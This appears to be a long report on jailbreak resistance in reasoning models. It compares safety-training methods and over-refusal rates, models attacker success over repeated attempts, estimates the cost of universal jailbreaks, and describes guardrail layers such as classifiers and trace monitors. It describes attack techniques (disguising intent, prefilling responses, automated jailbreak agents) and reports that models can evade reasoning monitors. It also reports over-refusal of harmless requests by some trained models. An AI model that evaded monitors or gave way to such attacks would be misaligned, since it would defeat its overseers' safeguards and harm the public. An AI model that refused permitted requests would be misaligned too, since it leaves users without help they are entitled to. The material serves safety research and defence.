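The values in the first row rise at first because a model that does very little reasoning can't work out the correct answer plus one, which is what the attacker wants it to give.

The last row matters most for a public service because it combines harmful requests with an attacking program that learns from failure. The program found a successful attack within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the scoring than to the model. Early on, the program tried removing any sign of bad intent, for example by turning a question about concealing a harmful plan into a general one about online privacy. OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer the privacy question, but the judge compared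 the answer with the original request and counted it as a successful attack.

This is a fair defence of the model's reasoning but only a partial one of the product. If an attacker can get the information they want by asking a harmless-looking question, extra thinking won't prevent it, because the model is following its policy correctly. The developer would have to change the policy, which would also keep the information from people with good reasons to ask.

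Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, they needed 15.6 to 16.8, with no upward trend. Of 80 successful prompts from other levels, 36% also worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The 17-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it is probably real, but the rates at the top three levels were all between 19% and 21%. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the attempts attackers needed but didn't stop them. The operator also pays for the extra thinking on every harmless request.

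An attacker can also try to make a model think less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it left o1-mini considerably more vulnerable. The prompt worked less well on o1-preview, though they note that a different one might succeed there.

They list four things a model needs to resist an attack: it must tell instructions apart from data, a policy must exist, the model must know that policy, and it must apply it correctly to unfamiliar cases. Extra thinking helps only with the last. That may be why thinking helped o1, which had learned a policy, but usually didn't help Qwen3, whose traces contain almost no safety checks.

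Later work found further limits to this result. The tests of gpt-oss and GPT-5-mini with attacks on the reasoning itself showed no clear benefit from higher reasoning effort. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports that the benefit fades when attackers can use a model's gradients, which requires access to its parameters, or can send it images as well as text. It also argues that extra computation can still help in these cases. Gradient attacks are mostly a concern for open-weight models, since users of a hosted service can't access the gradients, but anyone can upload an image.

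### Retraining open-weight models

Researchers outside the big companies can't retrain o1, so they have mostly worked on small models distilled from R1. Their methods differ in when they try to make the model safe.

The simplest approach is to fine-tune on examples of safe reasoning. SafeChain has 40,000 examples, with reasoning traces generated by R1 and filtered by a safety model. STAR-1 has only 1,000 examples, selected much more carefully and modelled on deliberative alignment.

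In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that such training sets can fail because they keep the usual structure of a trace, in which the model restates the problem and then solves it. This structure suits equations but leaves no natural place to ask whether to solve the problem at all. Their method, AltTrain, trains the model to restate the request, say in a sentence whether it is harmful and why, and then either stop or carry on. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took about 60 minutes on a single graphics card.

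Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, introduce PreSafe, a method that aims to make a model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. PreSafe builds on the observation that some models distilled from R1 are much safer with thinking switched off. They record which requests are refused by a safe model, such as the same model without thinking, and train a small classifier to predict those refusals. During fine-tuning, a temporary extra layer reads the reasoning model's activations on the prompt and is trained to match the classifier's prediction. This pushes the model to represent the decision in its activations before it writes anything. They discard the classifier and the extra layer after training, so the finished model takes no extra compute to run.

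Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume instead in *Self-ReSET* that some traces will always become unsafe, and teach the model to recover. During training, a detector checks each trace as the model writes it. When a trace becomes unsafe, they cut it off there and save what the model has written so far. They later make the model continue from that unsafe text, and reward it if it still reaches a safe answer. On harmless requests, they reward it only if it doesn't refuse.

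These researchers all tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1, so their results can be put side by side. In the table, the figure before each arrow is for the model without safety training. The first three rows come from In and colleagues, the fourth from Chen and colleagues, and the fifth from Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Training examples | ASR on WildJailbreak prompts (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Task score |
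|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 filtered traces from R1 | 90.8 → 83.2 | 0.4 → 0.4 | 58.1 → 56.7 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 curated examples | 90.8 → 42.0 | 0.4 → 21.2 | 58.1 → 56.0 |
| AltTrain | about 900 harmful requests, 100 harmless | 90.8 → 21.2 | 0.4 → 14.0 | 58.1 → 59.8 |
| PreSafe | about 5,000 harmful, 3,000 harmless | 59.2 → 14.0 to 24.8 (range for six models) | 4.4 → 7.0 | about the same or slightly better |
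| Self-ReSET | 1,500 harmful, 1,500 harmless | 51.2 → 5.4 | 3.6 → 1.6 | 44.4 → 47.1 |

The task scores in the first three rows are averages over three mathematics tests and one coding test. The last row gives the score on AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems.

The table doesn't support a ranking of the five methods. Before any of this training, the same model has an ASR of 51%, 59% or 91% on prompts from the same collection, depending on who tested it and with what judge. With STAR-1, the ASR was 42.0% in In and colleagues' test and 16.0% in Zhang and colleagues'. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and in those SafeChain was always the least effective method and the researchers' own was always the most effective. Researchers often find that their own method works best in this kind of research, so that result deserves some suspicion.

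Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 write harmful training requests in many different attack styles, so some of PreSafe's lead may come from its training data and not from the timing of the decision. They tested the timing separately on a 7-billion-parameter model. With the same training data, adding the extra layer cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 53.6% to 18.8%. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that most refusals are largely settled by the end of the prompt.

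In and colleagues also removed parts of their structure one at a time. Removing the sentence about harm raised the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers from 4.8% to 15.6%, averaged over six sets of requests and attacks. Removing the restatement of the problem lowered the rate to 1.6% but also lowered the task score by 3.5 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the restatement made answers safer and slightly improved the task score, so In and colleagues' claim that every step is essential is too strong.

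Of the three groups, only they reported a test with escalating conversations. The attacks succeeded 52.5% of the time against the untrained models, 32.5% after SafeChain, 22.5% after STAR-1 and 15% after AltTrain. The model often refused when the conversation began to turn towards the harmful goal. This is encouraging because the training data didn't need to include such conversations, but 15% is still a lot for a service with many users.

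### Recovering from a bad start

Recovery training addresses a weakness that the other methods mostly leave open. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can write the first words of its response, and a model trained only to start safely may not respond safely after a start written by someone else. Li and colleagues found that supplying the first words multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average. The rate for ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B rose from 0.6% to 96.5%.

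Zhang and colleagues tested whether the unsafe beginnings mattered by comparing Self-ReSET with the same reinforcement learning without them. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 44.0% to 17.2%, and Self-ReSET reduced it to 4.9%. Training on a fixed collection of unsafe beginnings reduced it only to 19.8%, no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The model seems to learn more from its own mistakes than from a fixed set, presumably because its own are the ones it would repeat.

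The hardest test used traces that others had manipulated to make a harmful request gradually seem reasonable. Without safety training, the two models distilled from R1 never recovered. After Self-ReSET, they recovered 23.5% and 37% of the time, compared with 3% and 1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Even with Self-ReSET, the attack still worked in most cases.

Penalising a model in training whenever a detector flags its reasoning trace as unsafe can hide a behaviour without removing it. Google, which accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning in training, cautions against this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). Self-ReSET avoids the most direct form of this pressure because it uses the detector only to choose where to cut the trace, and bases the reward on the final answer. OpenAI's successor to deliberative alignment likewise scores only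 the answer during reinforcement learning. But both deliberative alignment and AltTrain begin by training the model to imitate traces with the desired safety reasoning, so safety language in a trace is weak evidence that the model has become safer, and its answers under attack are better evidence.

### The safety tax

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that learned to reason from 1,000 worked problems, on 1,000 harmful requests. One version learned from SafeChain's long traces, and the other from direct refusals, each with the same short, fixed thought in place of a real trace. They measured reasoning on competition mathematics, a broader mathematics test and graduate-level science questions.

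| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, the original chat model | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain examples | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Training on direct refusals made the model very safe, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by 7 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Both took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics cards, so the downside was almost entirely lost ability.

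Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable with this sequence of training. But their results for two other models suggest that a given loss in reasoning doesn't always bring the same gain in safety. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distillation lost only 1 point on the science questions after training on SafeChain, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B, another model that learned to reason from a small set of worked problems, lost 8 points and became no safer, with harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

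The training data was also unusually one-sided, since every example was a harmful request. No examples showed the model that most questions deserve careful thought, and the direct refusals trained it to stop reasoning immediately. Some of the harmful requests were very mild. Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a question about a Spanish swear word. The original reasoning model eventually found the word, while the SafeChain version still tried to help but got it wrong.

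Later studies report a much smaller loss in task performance, or none. The task scores that In and colleagues report for five R1 distillations, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, average 63.4 without safety training, 64.3 after training with STAR-1, 63.6 with AltTrain and 58.6 with direct refusals. The loss from direct refusals was concentrated in the smaller models, with the 7-billion-parameter model losing 17 points and the 32-billion-parameter model only 0.3. Huang and colleagues had measured a 15-point loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model, though on different questions and possibly with different training settings.

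Safety training can still greatly reduce a strong model's reasoning ability when the model learns to imitate reasoning traces it didn't generate itself. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 60.0 on AIME 2024 before any safety training.

| Safety training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 score | ASR on WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0 | 44.0 |
| SafeChain | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| STAR-1 | 46.0 | 25.0 |
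| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 60.0 | 17.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 62.3 | 4.9 |

Both imitation methods lowered the model's score by at least 14 points, while neither reinforcement learning method lowered it. STAR-1 had done little damage to the R1 distillations, so the same 1,000 examples can harm one model much more than another. This is likely because, as Huang and colleagues suggest, training does less harm when the examples resemble what the model would have written anyway. R1's traces resemble those of models distilled from R1 more closely than those of Qwen3. Reinforcement learning avoids the problem by using the model's own text.

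Small gains in these tables mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer in a single run adds 3.3 points. The results show at most that the better methods cause no measurable loss, and they mainly cover mathematics and code, with a few checks of other abilities. Tests by In and colleagues showed that AltTrain barely changed accuracy on questions about supplied documents (from 71.7% to 72.0%) and slightly reduced it on a Chinese-language test (from 61.8% to 60.5%).

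### Is it just more refusals?

A sceptic could say that such training mostly teaches models to refuse more of everything. A mathematics test would never reveal this, because nobody refuses to solve an equation. The suspicion is reasonable. Ri and colleagues found that existing defences tend to raise over-refusal, and In and colleagues showed how easily it happens by changing the number of harmless requests in AltTrain's set. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama distillation:

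| Harmless training requests | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 84.8 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 52.0 |
| 50 | 3.7 | 25.2 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 14.0 |
| 500 | 73.8 | 0.8 |

With no harmless examples, the model looks extremely safe but is nearly useless on sensitive topics. With 500, it is hardly safer than before. Someone who reported only the middle column could therefore make the method look better by using fewer harmless examples.

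Some published methods do make models refuse harmless requests. Chen and colleagues gave six models 500 everyday instructions, and after training with Reasoning-to-Defend the models refused between 37% and 72% of them. With PreSafe they refused 7% to 14%, which is still high for instructions that don't even sound dangerous. However, the untrained models also refused 4% to 17%, so the judge may have counted some other unhelpful answers as refusals. Yong and Bach's remedy of 50 safety examples looked equally impressive, but they didn't test it on harmless requests.

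But fewer harmful answers don't always come with more refusals of harmless requests. Self-ReSET reduced both kinds of error in both R1 distillations, though over-refusal in Qwen3-8B rose from 1.2% to 3.6%. When In and colleagues enlarged AltTrain's training set from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, the 8-billion-parameter model's over-refusal fell from 14.0% to 2.4%, while its harmful answers stayed at about 5%. In the 7-billion-parameter model, over-refusal fell from 31.6% to 2.4% and harmful answers from 14.3% to 10.4%. With enough varied examples, these models evidently learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones somewhat better. Most attacks in these studies came from fixed collections, though, and an attacker who adapted to the retrained model would probably succeed more often.

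OpenAI's answer to the problem is to stop treating refusal as the goal. Yuan and colleagues found that o3 refused to explain how to ignite a firework compound from a distance when the wording sounded malicious, but gave full technical details when the same question was phrased neutrally. o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, which an attacker can easily disguise. In the newer method, called safe-completions, one judge scores how safe the answer is and another how helpful it is, each from 0 to 1, and the model earns

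reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed and dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and receives a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours it. Jailbreaks that hide the user's intention should also be less effective, because the judge scores the answer's content.

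Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with the older refusal method and one with safe-completions, and compared them on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completions model was safer on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes and about equally safe on plainly malicious ones. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where they scored more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Much of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with useful alternatives a higher one.

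This is the cleanest of OpenAI's comparisons, because only the safety training differed. It shows a developer can make a reasoning model safer on ambiguous requests without making it refuse more. But the prompts came from ordinary users, most of whom were presumably not trying to jailbreak the model, so the experiment doesn't measure how well safe-completions resist a determined attacker.

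## Why does public release require stronger safeguards?

About one attack prompt in twenty still worked on a small open-weight model trained with Self-ReSET, one of the more effective ways of training such models to resist jailbreaks. That rate might be good enough for a model that only a dozen known researchers can use. But a public service with millions of users would probably give harmful answers every day at that rate, because some users will try to jailbreak it and can try again after each refusal.

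### Partners, the public and downloads

Developers give people access to a model in three main ways, and each way puts the attacker in a different position.

| | Vetted partners | Public service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attack? | Staff of approved organisations, or someone who steals their access | Anyone who can open an account | Anyone who owns or rents suitable hardware |
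| How many attempts do they get? | Few, because there are few users | Very many in total, even if each account has a limit | As many as they can afford to run |
| Does the developer know who they are? | Yes | Often not reliably | No |
| Can the developer still intervene? | Yes, by questioning the partner or ending its access | Yes, by blocking messages, closing accounts or changing the safeguards | No, because it can't change or recall the copies |

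The operator of a public service may know little about its users. In June 2026, the US government barred non-citizens from using two versions of an Anthropic model, the public Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were citizens.

One organisation can also send an enormous number of messages. According to the same newsletter, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to copy Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges. The alleged aim wasn't to jailbreak the model, but if Anthropic is right, a determined group can send far more messages than a jailbreak search requires before the developer stops it.

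The operator of a hosted service can at least keep changing its defences. SecureBio, which tracks how models respond to dangerous biology requests, found that their scores change from one day to the next. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards. A published test of a hosted model can therefore go out of date within days, because the safeguards may have become stronger or weaker.

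An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights may not need a jailbreak. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), from FAR.AI, points to a growing body of research showing that people can get past an open-weight model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or altering its activations. Refusal training still deters casual misuse of such a model, but it does little to stop someone willing to retrain it. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models did worst on a new tracker of how models behave as agents. Even a top score on that tracker would be weak evidence of how a model would behave after a user retrained it.

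### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan tests each model with single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks for biological weapons and reports p, the chance that one attempt works. In November 2026, it put p at 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

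| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success, GPT-6.2 Astra | Chance of at least one success, Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| 11 | 27.7% | 50.5% |
| 24 | 50.7% | 78.5% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 99.8% |

The chance of at least one successful jailbreak passes 50% after 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Neon. Each attempt is less than half as likely to succeed on Astra as on Neon, but a patient attacker can easily make 13 more attempts.

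The formula also gives the highest success rate per attempt, p, that a developer could allow while keeping the chance of any success over k attempts at or below one half. This limit is 1 − 0.5^(1/k), or roughly 0.69 ÷ k when k is large. If 20 vetted users each made five attempts, the limit for those 100 attempts would be about 0.69%. For a public service that received a million attempts, it would be about 0.00007%, which is ten thousand times lower. These numbers of attempts are invented, but the limit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts whenever that number is large.

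Both of Gray Swan's rates are far above 0.00007%, so a public service also has to limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose an operator closes an account after five failed attempts. At Astra's rate, an attacker would have a 13.7% chance of success per account and would need about five accounts for a 50% chance. Closing accounts helps a lot if opening a new one requires proof of identity, but hardly at all if it requires only a new email address.

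Contests with many attackers show the same effect. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a 2025 talk that FAR.AI published, describes a month-long contest in which people made more than two million attempts to get AI agents to break their policies. Only about one chat in 25 led to a violation, but the attackers got every agent to violate a policy at least once.

### When attempts are not independent

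The formula can be badly wrong when someone repeats the same request. In Arena's test of open-weight agents, which 凤凰网 reported, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of the requests within five tries. The formula would give 95%, based on the model's average of 44.2% per try.

The main reason is that the 44.2% is an average over 735 requests, some much harder than others. Suppose M3.1 Flash never complied with 31% of them and complied 64% of the time with the other 69%. Its average would be about 44%, as Arena found, and five tries would succeed on about 69% of the requests, close to the measured 68.3%. Further tries would add almost nothing, because the model would always refuse the remaining requests. Other mixtures would also fit the two figures, and the real one surely has more than two groups. But whenever some requests are harder than others, putting the average rate into the formula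 overstates how many will succeed after repeated tries, because many of those tries go to requests that have already succeeded.

In Arena's tests, compliance also varied with the type of request. On average, the 15 models complied with 18.9% of requests for help with scams and 11.6% of requests for help with cyberattacks. Arena calls the results a preview. The tests did not include follow-ups to refusals, so they measure the effect of repeated attempts but not of a person changing approach after a refusal.

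Attackers differ in their success as much as requests do. Gray Swan's public contest figures cover 4,508 attackers, who made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models and succeeded in 2.8% of them. They averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, so nearly everyone would have succeeded at least once if every attempt had the same chance. But only 1,179 people, or 26%, broke a model, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have quit after a few messages, so skill may not explain the whole gap. Still, a few capable and persistent people pose a greater risk to an operator than the average success rate suggests.

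Attackers can also benefit when attempts are not independent. Someone who finds wording that works can reuse it on the next request or post it online, and the success rate for anyone who copies it may be close to 100%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was vulnerable to a jailbreak that people had already shared for its predecessor. Reasoning models can also automate the search for such weaknesses. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested four reasoning models as attackers in conversations with nine target models. For 68 of 70 harmful requests, at least one pairing produced an answer with the highest harm score.

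Gray Swan's rates therefore can't predict exactly when a particular attacker will succeed. The figures of 24 and 11 attempts apply to an attacker who tries something new each time, with an average chance of success. An attacker with one specific goal may succeed sooner or never.

### What does a reusable jailbreak cost?

For a public service, the cost of finding a jailbreak that works repeatedly may be more informative than the success rate of a single attempt. FAR.AI estimated this cost in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which calls a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one domain. FAR.AI tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

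Each domain has 72 requests. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous whatever the reason for asking, and half state a harmful purpose openly. Because the set includes both kinds, a jailbreak that only disguises bad intentions can't count as universal.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine into more than 100 million different attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500. They then tested the attacks in three stages:

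1. They tried every attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other requests, again requiring success on at least half.
3. They tried the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted those that worked on at least 75% as universal.

Most of the money went to attacks that had already shown some promise. An attack could pass in one domain and fail in another.

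| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's expertise raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini, the two weaker models. Someone with similar experience would typically need to try only one to three attacks to find a universal one, and would probably spend less than the random search did. The red-teamer found no universal attacks against Fable 5 or Sol.

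The cost depends on three things:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

The estimates for Fable 5 and Sol are lower bounds because the search found no working jailbreaks for either model. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all such attacks would. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the search could have missed many working jailbreaks. The bound is the same for both models in every domain, so it can't show which of them is stronger.

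The exact prices for the weaker models are also somewhat uncertain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24 as the price of a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues estimate $206 when they discount near-duplicate attacks and model an attacker who must confirm that a jailbreak is reliable. The lower figure apparently comes from dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker could afford either, and the ranking of the models stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

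### What FAR.AI's test leaves open

The launch statement also says that a $58 attack extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. Timm and colleagues' detailed results are less alarming. They found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the $58 is the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

Biology is also where the automated judge was least sensitive, missing 33% of the real successes in a sample that people labelled. Expert attacks on the older Grok 4.3 still produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology under the same definition, so the judge can't have missed a third of the successes of every attack. If it had, even a jailbreak that always worked would have scored only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge presumably misses mostly the less explicit answers. Grok 4.5's zero in biology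 probably does reflect some improvement, but it is weaker evidence than the zeros in cyber for Fable 5 and Sol, because the judge missed only 11% of successes in cyber.

xAI reports further progress with Grok 4.6. On a test from the company LatchBio, it was the strongest model at refusing disguised and hazardous biology tasks while still completing routine ones, and the only one to score above 50% on both. That is xAI's own account, and it concerns biology, where FAR.AI had already found Grok 4.5 to be least weak.

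A more important limit is that Timm and colleagues used only fixed attacks, some with scripted follow-up messages. They left out attacks that query a model repeatedly and adapt to its replies. These can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. They tested models in chat, not as agents with tools. Their judges checked whether answers were relevant and specific enough to use, but not whether they were correct. The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are best used to compare models.

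The test also doesn't show whether reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues ran most models at high reasoning effort because they believe it generally makes models harder to jailbreak, but comparisons of the same model with reasoning on and off have given mixed results. Higher effort can't explain why Fable 5 and Sol did so well, since they ran at only medium effort in the first stage.

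FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. It requires developers to ensure that no known or easily discovered version of these common attacks reliably lets someone get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that other developers already use, so a developer that falls short has little excuse. The launch statement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and meeting the standard is only weak evidence that a model is secure.

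The large gap between models in resistance to jailbreaks matters because attackers can choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses a request, an attacker can take it to Grok 4.5, and Fable 5's stronger safeguards will have achieved little if Grok can give equally useful help. They achieve much more where Fable 5 can do something dangerous that no easily jailbroken model can. A developer therefore has most reason to invest in safeguards when its model is more capable than everyone else's.

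### Restricting access to the strongest models

Anthropic handles this by offering the same model in two forms. In June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and let trusted organisations use Mythos 5 without them. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, when all paying customers got Fable 5.2 and only vetted groups got the version without safeguards.

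With Mythos, vetting provides much of the protection that safeguards provide for the public model. A partner doesn't need a jailbreak, so the danger is a dishonest employee or an intruder with stolen credentials. The formula for repeated attempts applies here too, with partners in place of attempts. If each partner had a hypothetical 1% chance per year of such a breach, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 9.6% with ten partners and 63% with 100. Vetting therefore offers less protection as the list of partners grows, even if every organisation on it is trustworthy.

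OpenAI instead restricted access to GPT-5.6 by staggering its release. On 26 June 2026, it gave a small group of trusted partners a preview and delayed the wider release at the US government's request. The Center for AI Safety writes that the request reportedly came from concerns about the model's cyber abilities. FAR.AI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's API by the week of 13 July, so the most restricted phase may have lasted less than three weeks.

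A staggered release gives the developer time to find weaknesses while few people can exploit them. The model will still face just as many jailbreak attempts once the public has access, so the delay is useful only if someone tests the safeguards during it and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find.

It is also hard to say when the delay should end. GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The White House has since announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading models, but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't use the framework to check a decision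 to hold back or release a model.

OpenAI accepted the delay but called it a "short-term step" and said it did not want such government control of access to become the long-term default. One good reason for that view is that restricted access also shuts out defenders and researchers. Someone who maintains a hospital's software needs to find the same flaws as an attacker. SecureBio makes a similar point about biology, where the knowledge that helps scientists design better therapies can also contribute to misuse. Large, well-known organisations are the most likely to pass vetting, while small companies and independent researchers may have to wait even if they would use the model responsibly.

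Researchers also need access to find weaknesses in the safeguards. Anthropic has invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and says it wants a standard that allows defensive uses while preventing misuse. That invitation is of little use to researchers who can't access the model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find jailbreaks still have no safe and reliable way to tell the companies.

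Whether these drawbacks are justified depends mainly on what attackers can get elsewhere. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak, Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activities than other public models did. If that was true, the restriction took the model away from defenders while hardly slowing attackers down. The case for restriction is much stronger when a model can find vulnerabilities that no public model can, because giving defenders early access lets them fix those vulnerabilities before attackers can use the model to find them. But this works only if the vetted group includes the people who maintain the vulnerable software, or people who will pass the findings on to them.

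## Which guardrails surround a deployed model, and what do they cost to run?

Anthropic gives customers it has not vetted access to its strongest model only with guardrails around it. In early 2025, one such guardrail, a pair of classifiers, added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model they guarded. By January 2026, the company's researchers had built a system with less than 4% of its predecessor's overhead, mainly because a check that uses almost no compute picks out the few conversations that need a more intensive one. Monitors that read a reasoning model's thinking trace still take a lot of compute, and OpenAI has found that its latest models can sometimes evade them.

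### What each layer can see

Trained refusals are part of the model itself. The table lists the layers that a company can add around it.

| Layer | What it reads | When it acts | What it tends to miss | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message | Before the answer | Requests in disguise or in pieces | A smaller model's pass over the prompt, and sometimes a short wait |
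| Activation probe | The model's activations | While the model writes | Little in published tests, but it raises more false alarms on harmless science | Almost nothing |
| Trace monitor | The thinking trace, often with the agent's actions | During or after the task | Intentions that the model leaves out of its trace | A lot of compute, because traces are long |
| Output classifier | The answer so far | While the model writes, so it can stop an answer midway | Coded language that makes sense only beside the question | A second model reading every token |
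| Fallback to a weaker model | Nothing itself, since it relies on another layer's flag | After a flag | Whatever the other layers missed | A second answer, usually a cheaper and worse one |
| Account enforcement | Patterns across many conversations | After the harm, in most cases | New accounts and resold access | Investigators' time |

Reasoning makes a guardrail more expensive to run if the guardrail processes the model's reasoning trace as well as its answer. If a model writes a 5,000-token trace and a 500-token answer, a classifier that checks both processes 11 times as much text as one that checks only the answer.

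Adding another guardrail helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If both filters miss the same attacks, the second adds to the running cost without stopping any more attacks.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

To train a classifier, a developer needs many examples of harmful conversations, and real ones are rare. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, had language models write the examples. They worked in four steps:

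1. They wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with producing restricted chemicals on a larger scale.
2. A model without refusal training wrote requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers to each.
3. They multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known types of jailbreak. A model also invented new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
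4. They fine-tuned one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and added ordinary harmless conversations to keep false alarms down.

The constitution makes the method flexible. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer adds a category, generates new examples and retrains.

At every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service cuts the answer off when the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as the model writes it, but the service can't take back what they have already read. In Anthropic's first large test, a software error let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer, and one apparent universal jailbreak depended on that error.

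For the test, the company invited 405 people to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a report. About 183 people actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

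That result has limited practical value because the system under attack refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that people could use, but tested it only with automated attacks.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden topic | All four weapon types | Chemical weapons |
| Attackers | People, for thousands of hours | A program, with 5,681 attempts unlike those in the training data |
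| Result | No universal jailbreak | ASR below 5%, against 86% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refused about 44% | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model |

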